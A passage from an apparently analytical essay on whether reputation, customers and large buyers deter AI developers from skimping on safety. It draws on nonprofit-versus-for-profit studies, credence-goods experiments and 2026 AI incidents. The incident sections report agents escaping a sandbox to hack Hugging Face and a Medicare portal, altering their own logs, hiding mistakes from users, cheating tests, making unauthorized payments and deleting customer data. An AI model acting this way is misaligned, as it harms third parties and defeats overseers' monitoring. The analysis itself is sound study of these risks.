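A company that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common limit would, because its rivals slow down less than it does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

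Assessors inside the companies could make such an agreement easier to enforce. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most advanced systems until release, because a company that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival responds. Assessors who see the internal models could report the breach sooner, if the terms of access allow it.

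More transparency can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that must decide when to stop racing for good and may not notice at once that a rival has stopped. If detection is very slow, the companies can end up racing forever, because one that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. If detection is somewhat faster, each company may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop. When the companies trust each other only moderately, this can break an agreement to stop early that would have held under slower detection. The agreement can hold again once detection is fast enough.

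## What other industries and experiments show

No leading AI developer is a nonprofit, so nobody can compare nonprofit and for-profit developers directly. Health care and child care have had both kinds of organization for decades. Economists have also run small laboratory markets, where they can change one rule at a time and count how often sellers cheat.

### Nursing homes

Across 13,693 American nursing homes in 1998, state inspectors found an average of 5.89 deficiencies per investor-owned home, 46.5% more than per nonprofit home. Investor-owned homes also had 31.7% fewer licensed nurses per patient, according to PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for public health insurance.

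Much of the raw gap of nearly 1.9 deficiencies per home has other explanations. After adjustment for residents' needs, location and facility type, investor ownership accounted for about 0.7 deficiencies, and belonging to a chain for another 0.6. Local wealth may matter too, since nonprofits have a larger share of nursing-home beds in richer American communities (Eggleston, 2024, *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government*).

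Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren ran a stricter test of the contract-failure argument on nursing homes in Minnesota, which do not compete on price. They expected for-profit homes to match nonprofits on qualities that families observe and understand, but to do worse on costly qualities that families cannot easily judge, and the data supported this. The result is some of the best evidence that legal form affects quality, because if nonprofits were just wealthier or more competent, they should do better on visible quality too.

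Families can easily misjudge the quality of care when a nursing home sedates its residents. A sedated resident needs less attention from staff, and a visiting daughter may notice only that her father is calm. Burton Weisbrod reported in *The Nonprofit Economy* (1988) that for-profit homes used roughly four times as much sedative per patient as church-owned nonprofits. But the people who run church homes may have religious reasons to treat residents well, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the difference comes from legal form or from the founders' concern for quality (b).

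Sicker people may also choose one kind of home more often than the other. Researchers can partly correct for this by using distance, since families tend to pick a nearby home for reasons unrelated to the resident's health. After this correction, long-stay residents who entered American nonprofit homes between January 2004 and June 2005 still went to the hospital less often than those who entered for-profit homes. This may be partly because nonprofits wait longer before sending residents there.

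*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used distance in the same way to study nursing homes bought by private-equity firms. These firms usually borrow heavily to buy a company and plan to sell it within a few years. Their ownership raised deaths among short-stay Medicare patients by about 11%, and nurse staffing fell. Most American nursing homes are for-profit, so this result mainly shows that some for-profit owners cut more than others. It fits the prediction that a low discount factor (β) weakens reputation, and suggests that a change of owners can matter even if the legal form stays the same.

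The total effect of for-profit ownership on nursing homes looks moderate. PNHP reports that a review of mostly American studies attributed about 7,000 of 80,000 bedsore cases in American nursing homes to for-profit ownership. Replacing for-profit homes with nonprofits would add about 500,000 hours of nursing care a day, or roughly half an hour for each resident of a for-profit home.

Families seem to notice legal form. Data on Wisconsin nursing homes from 1984 to 1995 indicate that customers preferred nonprofits. *Wolves in sheep's clothing* (Jones, Propper and Smith, 2017) examined whether bad homes take advantage of this trust. When more information about nursing-home quality became public, families had less need to rely on legal form. The nonprofit share of homes then fell, and the worst nonprofits were the most likely to close or convert. Some low-quality homes had apparently been using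 nonprofit status to appear trustworthy. An AI developer with poor safety practices could use public benefit status in the same way at lower cost, because the status does not limit what shareholders receive.

Anyone judging by nursing homes would probably overestimate how much money an AI developer could save by skimping on safety. A home that cuts its night staff saves on every resident, whereas a developer pays for most tests once per model and spreads the cost over millions of customers. But a developer is also tempted to skimp to save time, and the comparison misses this because a nursing home gains little by being first.

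### Hospitals and hospices

In the early 1990s, California began paying hospitals much more if they treated many poor patients. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), Mark Duggan used this change to compare how different types of hospitals respond to financial incentives. Private nonprofit hospitals pursued the newly profitable patients as eagerly as for-profit ones did. Both mostly added the money to their financial assets, and the health of the poor did not measurably improve.

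Duggan's result is hard to reconcile with Glaeser and Shleifer's prediction that a richer nonprofit spends more on quality. The payments depended on which patients a hospital took, so they were not quite gifts, but the hospitals were free to spend them on better care. The result suggests that managers of a large nonprofit can value a dollar of surplus nearly as much as owners do, which would put the value of a nonprofit dollar (δ) close to 1. A nonprofit AI developer that wanted money for its next model might well behave the same way.

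When a hospital changes its legal form, researchers can compare the same institution before and after. *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that in the first two years after a hospital became for-profit, more patients died, staffing fell and profits rose sharply. The harm was much smaller in later years. Hospitals that converted in the other direction showed no such decline in quality.

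Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) did not find this harm in a later period. They compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved, with no detectable change in death rates or quality of care. By then the government was publishing quality scores for hospitals, which may have made skimping riskier. But hospitals often convert when they are in financial trouble, and the ones that converted in the 2000s may have differed from those that converted earlier.

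Both results are only loosely relevant to OpenAI's reorganization. OpenAI already had outside investors before 2025, so it changed less than a nonprofit hospital does when an investor buys it. A rise in deaths also shows up in hospital records within two years, while weaker protection against rare AI disasters might not show up at all.

Eggleston cites research comparing private suppliers with government, which found that private contractors ran buses more efficiently but private ambulances led to more deaths. Passengers can easily tell whether a bus arrived, but patients can hardly judge an ambulance crew. This supports the general worry that private suppliers do worse when customers can't judge quality, but it doesn't show that nonprofits would do better.

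Hospices suggest that nonprofits might also deliver good care to attract donations. The health economist Christina Marsh Dalton explains in *Quality in healthcare*, on the blog tinamarshdalton, that many families give money to a hospice after a relative has died there. Studies have put donations at 14% to 19% of nonprofit hospices' revenue. Families decide how much to give after they have seen the care, as they would with a tip.

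For-profit hospices tend to serve groups that are less likely to donate. Any difference in quality between for-profit and nonprofit hospices could therefore come from the choice of patients or from the donations, rather than from the rule that nonprofits cannot pay out profits. AI developers get almost no such donations. Their customers can reward good work only by buying again, and a for-profit developer values repeat business as much as a nonprofit does.

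Dalton also found that nonprofit hospitals in California were much less likely than for-profit ones to outsource medical services such as cardiology and emergency care. She attributes this to physicians having more influence in hospitals without shareholders. If that is right, an AI developer might protect quality by giving its safety researchers more power, whatever its legal form. But keeping a service in-house does not show that patients got better care.

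### Child care

Trained observers who score how staff treat children usually rate nonprofit child-care centers in the United States and Canada above for-profit ones. Such treatment is much harder to specify in a contract than the number of children per teacher. Vlassopoulos judges that the average differences are not overwhelming and that some for-profit centers are good and some nonprofit ones are bad. He argues that this contradicts the strong version of contract failure theory, which holds that only nonprofits deliver high quality.

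Vlassopoulos gives two further reasons for doubt. In some places nonprofits receive more public money, or free space and utilities, and could afford better care for that reason alone. For-profit centers may also offer other advantages, such as longer hours or a convenient location, to parents who willingly accept somewhat lower quality in return.

His own explanation relies on reputation. In his model, patient founders run high-quality for-profit centers, but the for-profit sector also serves the parents who care less about quality. Nonprofits could then have higher average quality even though many for-profit centers are excellent.

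This explanation fits the facts, but the numbers in his example make it a weak argument for reputation. In the example, impatient founders deliver quality 1 as for-profits and 2 as nonprofits. At m = 10, patient for-profits all deliver 11. In that case, if few founders fall in the narrow range where only nonprofits keep their best promises, nonprofits have the higher average only when fewer than one in ten for-profit founders is patient. A consistent nonprofit lead would then mean that reputation works for only a few for-profit centers.

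Reputation should work better in child care than in AI safety. Parents visit every day, talk to one another and can often find another center nearby. AI customers have only a few leading developers to choose from and see much less of the work that protects them.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

In the laboratory, researchers can rule out subsidies and the choice of patients. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran an experiment with 936 students in groups of four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a large problem and did not know which. The seller knew, and could give either a cheap treatment that fixed only small problems or an expensive one that fixed both.

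The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. A buyer whose problem was fixed gained 10 points minus the price, and anyone who did not trade got 1.6. Sellers could undertreat by giving the cheap treatment for a large problem, or overcharge by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. Undertreatment more closely resembles skimping on AI safety.

The game lasted 16 rounds, and the researchers varied four rules. Reputation let buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among all four sellers. Verifiability let buyers see which treatment they got, and liability required sellers to fix the problem. Efficiency in the table is the share of possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

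| Rules in force | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | impossible | 16% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | impossible | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 84% |

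Reputation alone made buyers more trusting without getting them better treatment. More of them traded, and sellers' average earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points a round. Buyers earned 0.75 points, less than half what they would have received by staying out of the market.

Reputation did more when buyers could also see what the seller had done. In that case, adding reputation and competition reduced undertreatment from 60% to 36%. Buyers still did not know whether the treatment was the right one, much as a bank might learn which tests an AI developer ran without knowing whether they were enough. This supports combining reputation with outside checks.

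Liability worked best by far, but the experiment enforced it by making undertreatment impossible, and courts can't do that. Dulleck and colleagues note that it is often hard to prove that an outcome was bad or that the buyer did not cause it. Buyers also paid more under liability, an average of 7.77 points instead of 7.08.

The experiment made it hard for reputation to work. Everyone knew the game would end after 16 rounds, so selfish and fully rational sellers had no reason to build a reputation unless they also faced competition. Buyers knew only their own history with each seller. A buyer with a small problem could never discover that the seller would have undertreated a large one. Dulleck and colleagues think this last point may explain why other researchers found that reputation had large effects in a similar game where buyers detected all cheating.

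Even with no rules in force, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. These sellers gained nothing by it, so some people do have the personal concern for quality that Glaeser and Shleifer assume. Where buyers could not recognize sellers, undertreatment also hurt honest sellers, because buyers traded again in the next round 57% of the time after good treatment but only 32% after undertreatment.

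### What low prices do to honesty

In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) repeated the experiment with reputation and competition, running eight markets under each set of rules. When sellers set their own prices, they undertreated 58.5% of buyers with large problems in the first nine rounds, close to the 59.2% that Dulleck and colleagues found in the same rounds.

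Mimra and colleagues then fixed the prices at 4 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. Undertreatment over the first nine rounds was 28%, compared with 61% under price competition. A further test with prices of 3 and 7 gave similar results.

Under price competition, sellers who had cheated could win customers back with a discount. The average price for the expensive treatment fell from 7.30 points before a seller's first undertreatment to 6.04 afterward. Under fixed prices, sellers could not offer discounts, and buyers they had cheated returned less often.

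From the tenth round on, the experimenters cut the fixed prices to 0 and 3, and undertreatment rose to 87%. A seller who gave the expensive treatment at those prices lost at least 3 points. The result agrees with Klein and Leffler's argument that buyers have to pay more than cost to keep sellers honest. It also suggests that a price war among AI developers would be bad for hidden safety work, even if customers could still identify and leave a careless developer.

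Showing buyers every other buyer's history did not significantly reduce undertreatment under either pricing rule. This is some evidence against the idea that customers only need to share what they know. But the histories recorded only what buyers could see, and an audit would add information that no buyer has.

### Repair shops and taxis

Real sellers have more to lose than participants in laboratory experiments, and they do not know when their dealings with a customer will end. Henry Schneider took a car with known defects to repair garages. At some he gave a nearby address and said he wanted a regular mechanic, and at others he said he was moving away. Mimra and colleagues report that he found many unnecessary repairs and many needed repairs left undone, but no evidence that the prospect of repeat business reduced either problem.

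Ratings can still help. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023), a field experiment with computer repairs, found that online ratings led customers to shops with suitable quality at reasonable prices, especially on sites that filtered out untrustworthy reviews. But customers can't rate the security of model weights as they can a repair, because they can't see whether it works.

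*What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) used undercover tests of German garages by the country's automobile association. Garages with little concern for their reputation or with serious money problems had a stronger incentive to overcharge, while competition and competence reduced that incentive. The result on money problems fits the prediction that a firm close to failure cares less about future sales. But the researchers did not assign garages to these conditions, so bad management may cause both the money problems and the overcharging.

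Sellers also cheat the customers who seem to know least. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe an experiment with 348 taxi rides in Athens. Drivers' detours were about twice as long for passengers who seemed new to the city as for local passengers, and seeming not to know the fares raised the rate of overcharging from 6% to 22%. An AI developer is less able to do this because it usually sells the same model to everyone. If a well-informed bank insists on better testing, less informed customers benefit too.

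### When AI agents do the buying

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in place of the students. For each set of rules, they ran 15 markets of 16 rounds, with four copies of the model acting as sellers and four as buyers. They gave some sellers no particular goal and told others to maximize their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximize the two sides' joint earnings.

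The table compares them with the students studied by Dulleck and colleagues, in markets with reputation and competition but no other safeguards. Earnings are averages per round.

| Sellers | Undertreatment | Buyer's earnings | Seller's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64% | 0.94 | 2.65 |
| AI, no stated goal | 87% | 2.87 | 2.17 |
| AI, own earnings | 100% | 0.87 | 1.57 |
| AI, fairness | 5% | 4.42 | 0.93 |
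| AI, joint earnings | 3% | 6.42 | −1.06 |

The sellers' instructions mattered far more than reputation. The AI buyers looked mainly at price and rarely considered whether a low or high price gave the seller a reason to cheat. Once prices had fallen far enough, nearly all of them bought, and they kept buying from sellers who had cheated them.

Reputation made buyers worse off when sellers maximized their own earnings. The four buyers together earned 55 dollars over the game when they could recognize sellers and 160 dollars when they could not. They would have earned 102 dollars by never buying anything. When sellers had no stated goal, reputation helped the buyers, who earned 184 dollars with it and 103 dollars without it.

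If companies let agents like these choose their AI suppliers, customer sanctions could weaken. A developer that skimped on safety work customers can't see could charge less and win the agents' business. In a typical round, about three of the four buyers chose the same seller, so such a developer could also grow quickly.

Companies could try to prevent this by telling their agents to drop any supplier that had a serious lapse. Erlei and Meub did not test such an instruction, and they used a single model that is now a year old.

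The honest sellers are weak evidence for mission-driven developers, because they followed a fixed instruction that they could not drop when it became costly. The ones that maximized joint earnings also lost money, which no company can do for long. A stated goal helps a seller win trust only if buyers can see it. Erlei and Meub cite an earlier experiment in which people acting as sellers could hand their decisions to an AI with a published goal. Sellers who cared about their customers used this to win business from selfish ones. When the goal was hidden, buyers trusted AI sellers less than human ones.

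## Whether AI customers notice and punish safety failures

Reputation can restrain an AI developer only if people learn of its lapses and customers then take business away. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than 20 cases in which their AI agents broke rules or entered other organizations' computers, mostly during training and testing. How these cases became known and what happened afterward provide a rough test of both conditions.

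### How the incidents came to light

The best-known case began in July as a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that should have had no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, OpenAI found the first evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

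OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal security alert led to this discovery, but Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (2026) says that Hugging Face informed OpenAI. One OpenAI team had seen an agent with unauthorized internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not realize that agents were using a makeshift message board to help one another.

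OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents.

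OpenAI also reviewed its old runs and found that an agent had hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had logged the breach by August 12 but waited until September 10 to report it, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. Altman had met the deputy prime minister on September 1 without mentioning the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

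In one case at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on random webpages. Through one of those pages, it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, nine days after discovering it. They then found it in their website's records, marked as spam (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

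Outsiders exposed one incident that OpenAI had kept to itself. Its agents had made thousands of edits to a little-used German programming wiki, where they traded tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers documented the edits, and Reuters reported on them in September. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

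The table compares these cases with two others. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) describes how an OpenAI model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted customers' files and entire databases.

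| Incident | Who found it | Time until the developer's role was public | Could customers have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 10 days | No |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Outside researchers, though OpenAI staff knew | About 16 weeks | Only by reading the wiki |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI | 14 weeks | No |
| Cryptocurrency payment (OpenAI) | OpenAI | 16 weeks | No |
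| First three break-ins (Anthropic) | Anthropic | At least 13 weeks for the earliest | No |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | Anthropic | 12 weeks | No |
| Deleted files (OpenAI) | Customers | None | Yes, at once |

The deleted files were the only problem customers could easily notice. In most of the other cases, they depended on the developer to find the problem and disclose it publicly.

These incidents exposed weaknesses in work that customers never see, though they do not prove that either developer skimped. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the hacking test. Anthropic conceded that it would have helped to check its partner's test machines for internet access and to watch the logs in real time.

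### How much detection this amounts to

The delays weaken deterrence only slightly. With a yearly discount factor (β) of 0.82, a punishment that comes three months late deters about 5% less. The number of lapses that never surface matters far more, and nobody can count them.

Many of the known cases trace back to one event, the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI set up its disclosure page afterward, and its announcement prompted Anthropic to begin a review. If Hugging Face had not gone public, OpenAI's own alert might still have revealed the attack, but OpenAI would have been under less pressure to publish it. The detection probability (p) therefore seems to vary over time, unlike the steady yearly chance assumed in the earlier calculations. It may stay close to zero for months until one exposure brings out a backlog of old lapses.

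Such a backlog exists only because the companies stored their transcripts, and a developer that keeps fewer records has less to find. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception. But no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitors or erased log evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

Monitoring may become harder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put a lot of work into altering the logs of their own actions. Nolan reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's.

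On the other hand, OpenAI says it now monitors all of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations. Its most recent disclosed incident happened on October 6 and was public by October 16, a much shorter delay than for the June incidents. But outside testers found gaps in its internal monitoring during the year.

### What safety ratings tell a buyer

A buyer who cannot follow all these reports could look at a rating. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies. They used public information and the companies' own answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

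None of the three failing companies answered the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect the missing answers. Mistral said the criteria do not suit developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Buyers choosing among the top three companies will find only small differences in their scores. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists these as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, and warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

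The timing of the index illustrates that warning. It came out on July 7 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The main phase of the attack on Hugging Face began the next day, during one of OpenAI's tests. A bank that relied on the ranking would have had no warning of the attack. The ranking was not necessarily wrong, because running many tests is a different skill from containing the models during them.

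Raters mostly work from documents. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and an outsider can compare these much more easily than the companies' internal practices. Some commitments in these documents have also become weaker. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index's reviewers found four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development.

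### What customers did

OpenAI's sales show no clear sign that customers punished it. Its revenue in the third quarter, when the Hugging Face, wiki and Medicare incidents all became public, was almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. A year earlier, ChatGPT alone had just over 800 million.

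OpenAI's growth may have stalled afterward. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A delayed reaction to the incidents could explain a stall, but stronger competition would explain it just as well.

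The figure is lower than the $70 billion that news reports gave in September because of a difference in accounting, not because customers left in large numbers. Axios later explained that the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full.

Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins in the same month as OpenAI, so it can't serve as an incident-free comparison. In September Google acknowledged that Gemini had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May, and Meta disclosed an intrusion too, Mynavi News reports. A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI over such an incident had no large American developer with an obviously better record to switch to.

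Economists often measure punishment with an event study, which compares a company's share price after bad news with the price predicted from the rest of the market's movements. No published event study seems to cover these incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they disclosed them. Someone could study Alphabet's share price around Google's announcement, but a company worth trillions of dollars can gain or lose tens of billions on an ordinary day, so an expected loss of a few billion would be hard to detect. The price might also fall because investors feared fines, even if no customers left.

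Evidence about what business buyers ask is mostly anecdotal. Much of it comes from sellers, such as the Anthropic and Salesforce executives Kahn interviewed, and sellers benefit if people believe that safety attracts customers. A survey asking buyers which suppliers they had dropped since July, and why, would be much better evidence.

The file deletions may be the best test, because customers suffered the damage and knew whose product had caused it. But OpenAI had warned of the risk, so some of those customers may have blamed themselves. The number of affected customers who canceled is not public.

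### What courts, governments and investors did

A nonprofit and a government reacted more visibly than customers did. The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Australia set up a taskforce and said it would examine whether OpenAI was criminally liable for the Medicare breach.

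OpenAI reportedly raised only half of what it sought from investors in November. Safety worries may be one reason, but its large losses could also explain the shortfall.

The developers also took steps that slowed their own work, a serious disadvantage in a race, even though they had not visibly lost customers. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible for the attack and delayed its most advanced training runs. In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The companies may have feared regulators or future customers, or they may simply have been alarmed by what their models had done, as OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" suggests.

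Lawsuits over harm to users have been more serious for some companies than for others. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after families sued over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running.

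Two days after the bankruptcy announcement, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says its protections for young users lead the industry.

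A $1 billion judgment would have nearly equaled Character.AI's value at around its peak. For OpenAI, it would be less than 0.1% of its value, or about nine days' revenue. The same harm can therefore ruin a small developer but barely affect a large one, unless courts order product changes or award much larger damages.

Character.AI's failure is weak evidence that customers punish unsafe products. A buyer probably would not have paid $32 million for the platform if it expected every user to leave. The lawsuits probably did more damage than angry users, although companies also go bankrupt for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, reputation had little effect even though it should have had a fairly strong one, since the victims were the company's own users. Many of the remaining users are adults who may not have felt at risk.

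A lawsuit can also influence customers by revealing internal records they would otherwise never see, as in Baker and Choi's model. If the state suits reveal such records, OpenAI could lose business regardless of the damages it pays.

### Why customers may not have reacted

Customers may not care about harm to strangers. According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack affected no customer data or product. The other victims included a government agency and a police department. The bank example and Trout's argument both imply that customers will do little about such harm. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of how customers would respond to a lapse that endangered the customers themselves.

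Customers may also have judged the incidents minor. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Many of the agents were unreleased models running without the safeguards of public products, so a bank could reasonably assume the version it buys is safer.

But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part in the attack and copied private test data into a public dataset. During training, many copies of the model wrote themselves notes to hide mistakes from users, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This should matter to a bank, which can normally judge a model's reliability after a few months of use, but not if the model conceals its errors.

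Customers didn't react before the disclosures because they didn't know about the incidents, but that explains less of their inaction afterward. Even a customer who has read every report cannot tell which developer is the most careless, because a company that searches harder will find more incidents. OpenAI has disclosed 19 cases on its page, but customers can't tell from that number alone whether its agents misbehave more often than other companies' agents.

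Existing customers may stay after a safety failure because switching is expensive, but new customers don't face that expense. If it were the main reason customers stayed, OpenAI would be keeping its existing customers while new ones went elsewhere. If customers were indifferent to safety failures, existing customers would stay and new ones would keep signing up as before. Developers could settle the question by publishing monthly figures for new and departing customers, but they do not.

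The most likely explanations seem to be that customers are indifferent to harm to strangers and unsure which developer is worse. Both apply even to a customer who knows about the incidents and could easily switch.

### Whether punishing disclosure teaches silence

In Choi's model, customers see every result, so a seller cannot avoid a boycott by keeping quiet. But in many of these incidents, the developer held almost the only record of what happened. If customers had punished developers for each report, developers might have reported fewer incidents.

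The German wiki incident suggests that this worry is realistic. OpenAI learned of it while under criticism over Hugging Face and did not disclose it, according to the Reuters report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to stay silent, and said it had not disclosed the incident because it resembled ones it had already shared.

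Suppose customers withdraw $10 million of business from a developer that admits a lapse, and the same amount from one caught hiding a lapse. Hiding then costs less on average unless exposure is certain. If the chance of exposure is one in four, customers have to withdraw more than $40 million from a developer caught hiding a lapse to make admitting it the better choice.

The most customers can do to punish a developer is take away all their future business. For the developer in the earlier example, with an honest profit of 40 million a year, that business was worth 180 million. If a hidden lapse has a 5% chance of exposure, hiding it costs 9 million on average, so a developer that saves 10 million by skimping still comes out ahead by keeping quiet. It will admit the lapse only if admission costs less than 9 million, so voluntary disclosure cannot deter skimping any more than the risk of outside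 exposure does.

Disclosure is still valuable because it lets victims repair the damage, and it prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems. Anthropic's review found break-ins that the victims had missed and that probably nobody would have learned of otherwise. If many customers had left Anthropic over that report, other developers would have had a good reason not to read their old transcripts. Customers' mild reaction may have weakened the incentive to prevent incidents, but it also made searching for them less risky.

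OpenAI's new disclosure policy only partly helps customers notice safety failures. According to IT-Online, the company will give priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behavior and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These disclosures suit researchers who want to understand what can go wrong, but a customer deciding whether to leave also needs to know how often familiar failures recur, and the policy gives OpenAI the least reason to publish those repeats. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quotes the analyst Lian Jye Su, who calls the policy a step in the right direction but notes that it is "internal and voluntary".

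Reporting laws and embedded assessors could raise the chance of exposure, but outside investigators may have reasons to hold back. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let them examine only about one week of events and spend only a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend entirely on OpenAI for access and want to stay on good terms with it.

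## When a few large buyers do most of the spending

Most customers could not have discovered the 2026 incidents themselves, and the developer would have lost almost no revenue if a small firm had left over them. A buyer that spends a billion dollars a year can find out more and do more about it.

Suppose a thorough review of a developer's safety work costs $5 million. That is fifty times the annual bill of a firm that spends $100,000 a year on AI, but only 0.5% of the bill of a buyer that spends $1 billion. The large buyer can also afford lawyers to write detailed contract terms, and staff who remember how the developer behaved three years ago. If it decides to leave, it doesn't have to persuade other buyers to join it.

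The Pentagon is one such buyer. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Ordinary customers never get to examine a developer's security like that. But a clearance does not establish that a company tested its models well, and government lawyers later conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Large buyers can get access to a developer's work more easily than they can understand its models.

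### How large a share has to leave

If only customers with a share s of sales react to a lapse, the loss from punishment falls from L to sL, and honesty pays if

β ≥ B/(B + psL)

In the bank example, B equals L, so if detection is certain, β must be at least 1/(1 + s). If customers who account for a quarter of sales leave together, this minimum is 0.8.

| Who reacts | Chance that they detect a lapse | β needed |
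|---|---|---|
| All customers | 5% | 0.95 |
| Customers with a quarter of sales | 100% | 0.80 |
| Customers with a quarter of sales | 50% | 0.89 |
| One customer with a tenth of sales | 100% | 0.91 |

Because deterrence depends on p times s, a few buyers who inspect carefully can deter lapses more than a whole market that rarely learns of them. At the earlier β of 0.82, buyers who account for a quarter of sales provide just enough deterrence if they catch every lapse, but far too little if they catch half.

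A large buyer's share of sales can overstate its share of profit, since large buyers usually negotiate discounts. If a quarter of sales brings in only an eighth of profit, β has to be 0.89 even with certain detection. But smaller customers may take a large buyer's exit as a warning and leave too.

### Anthropic's largest customers

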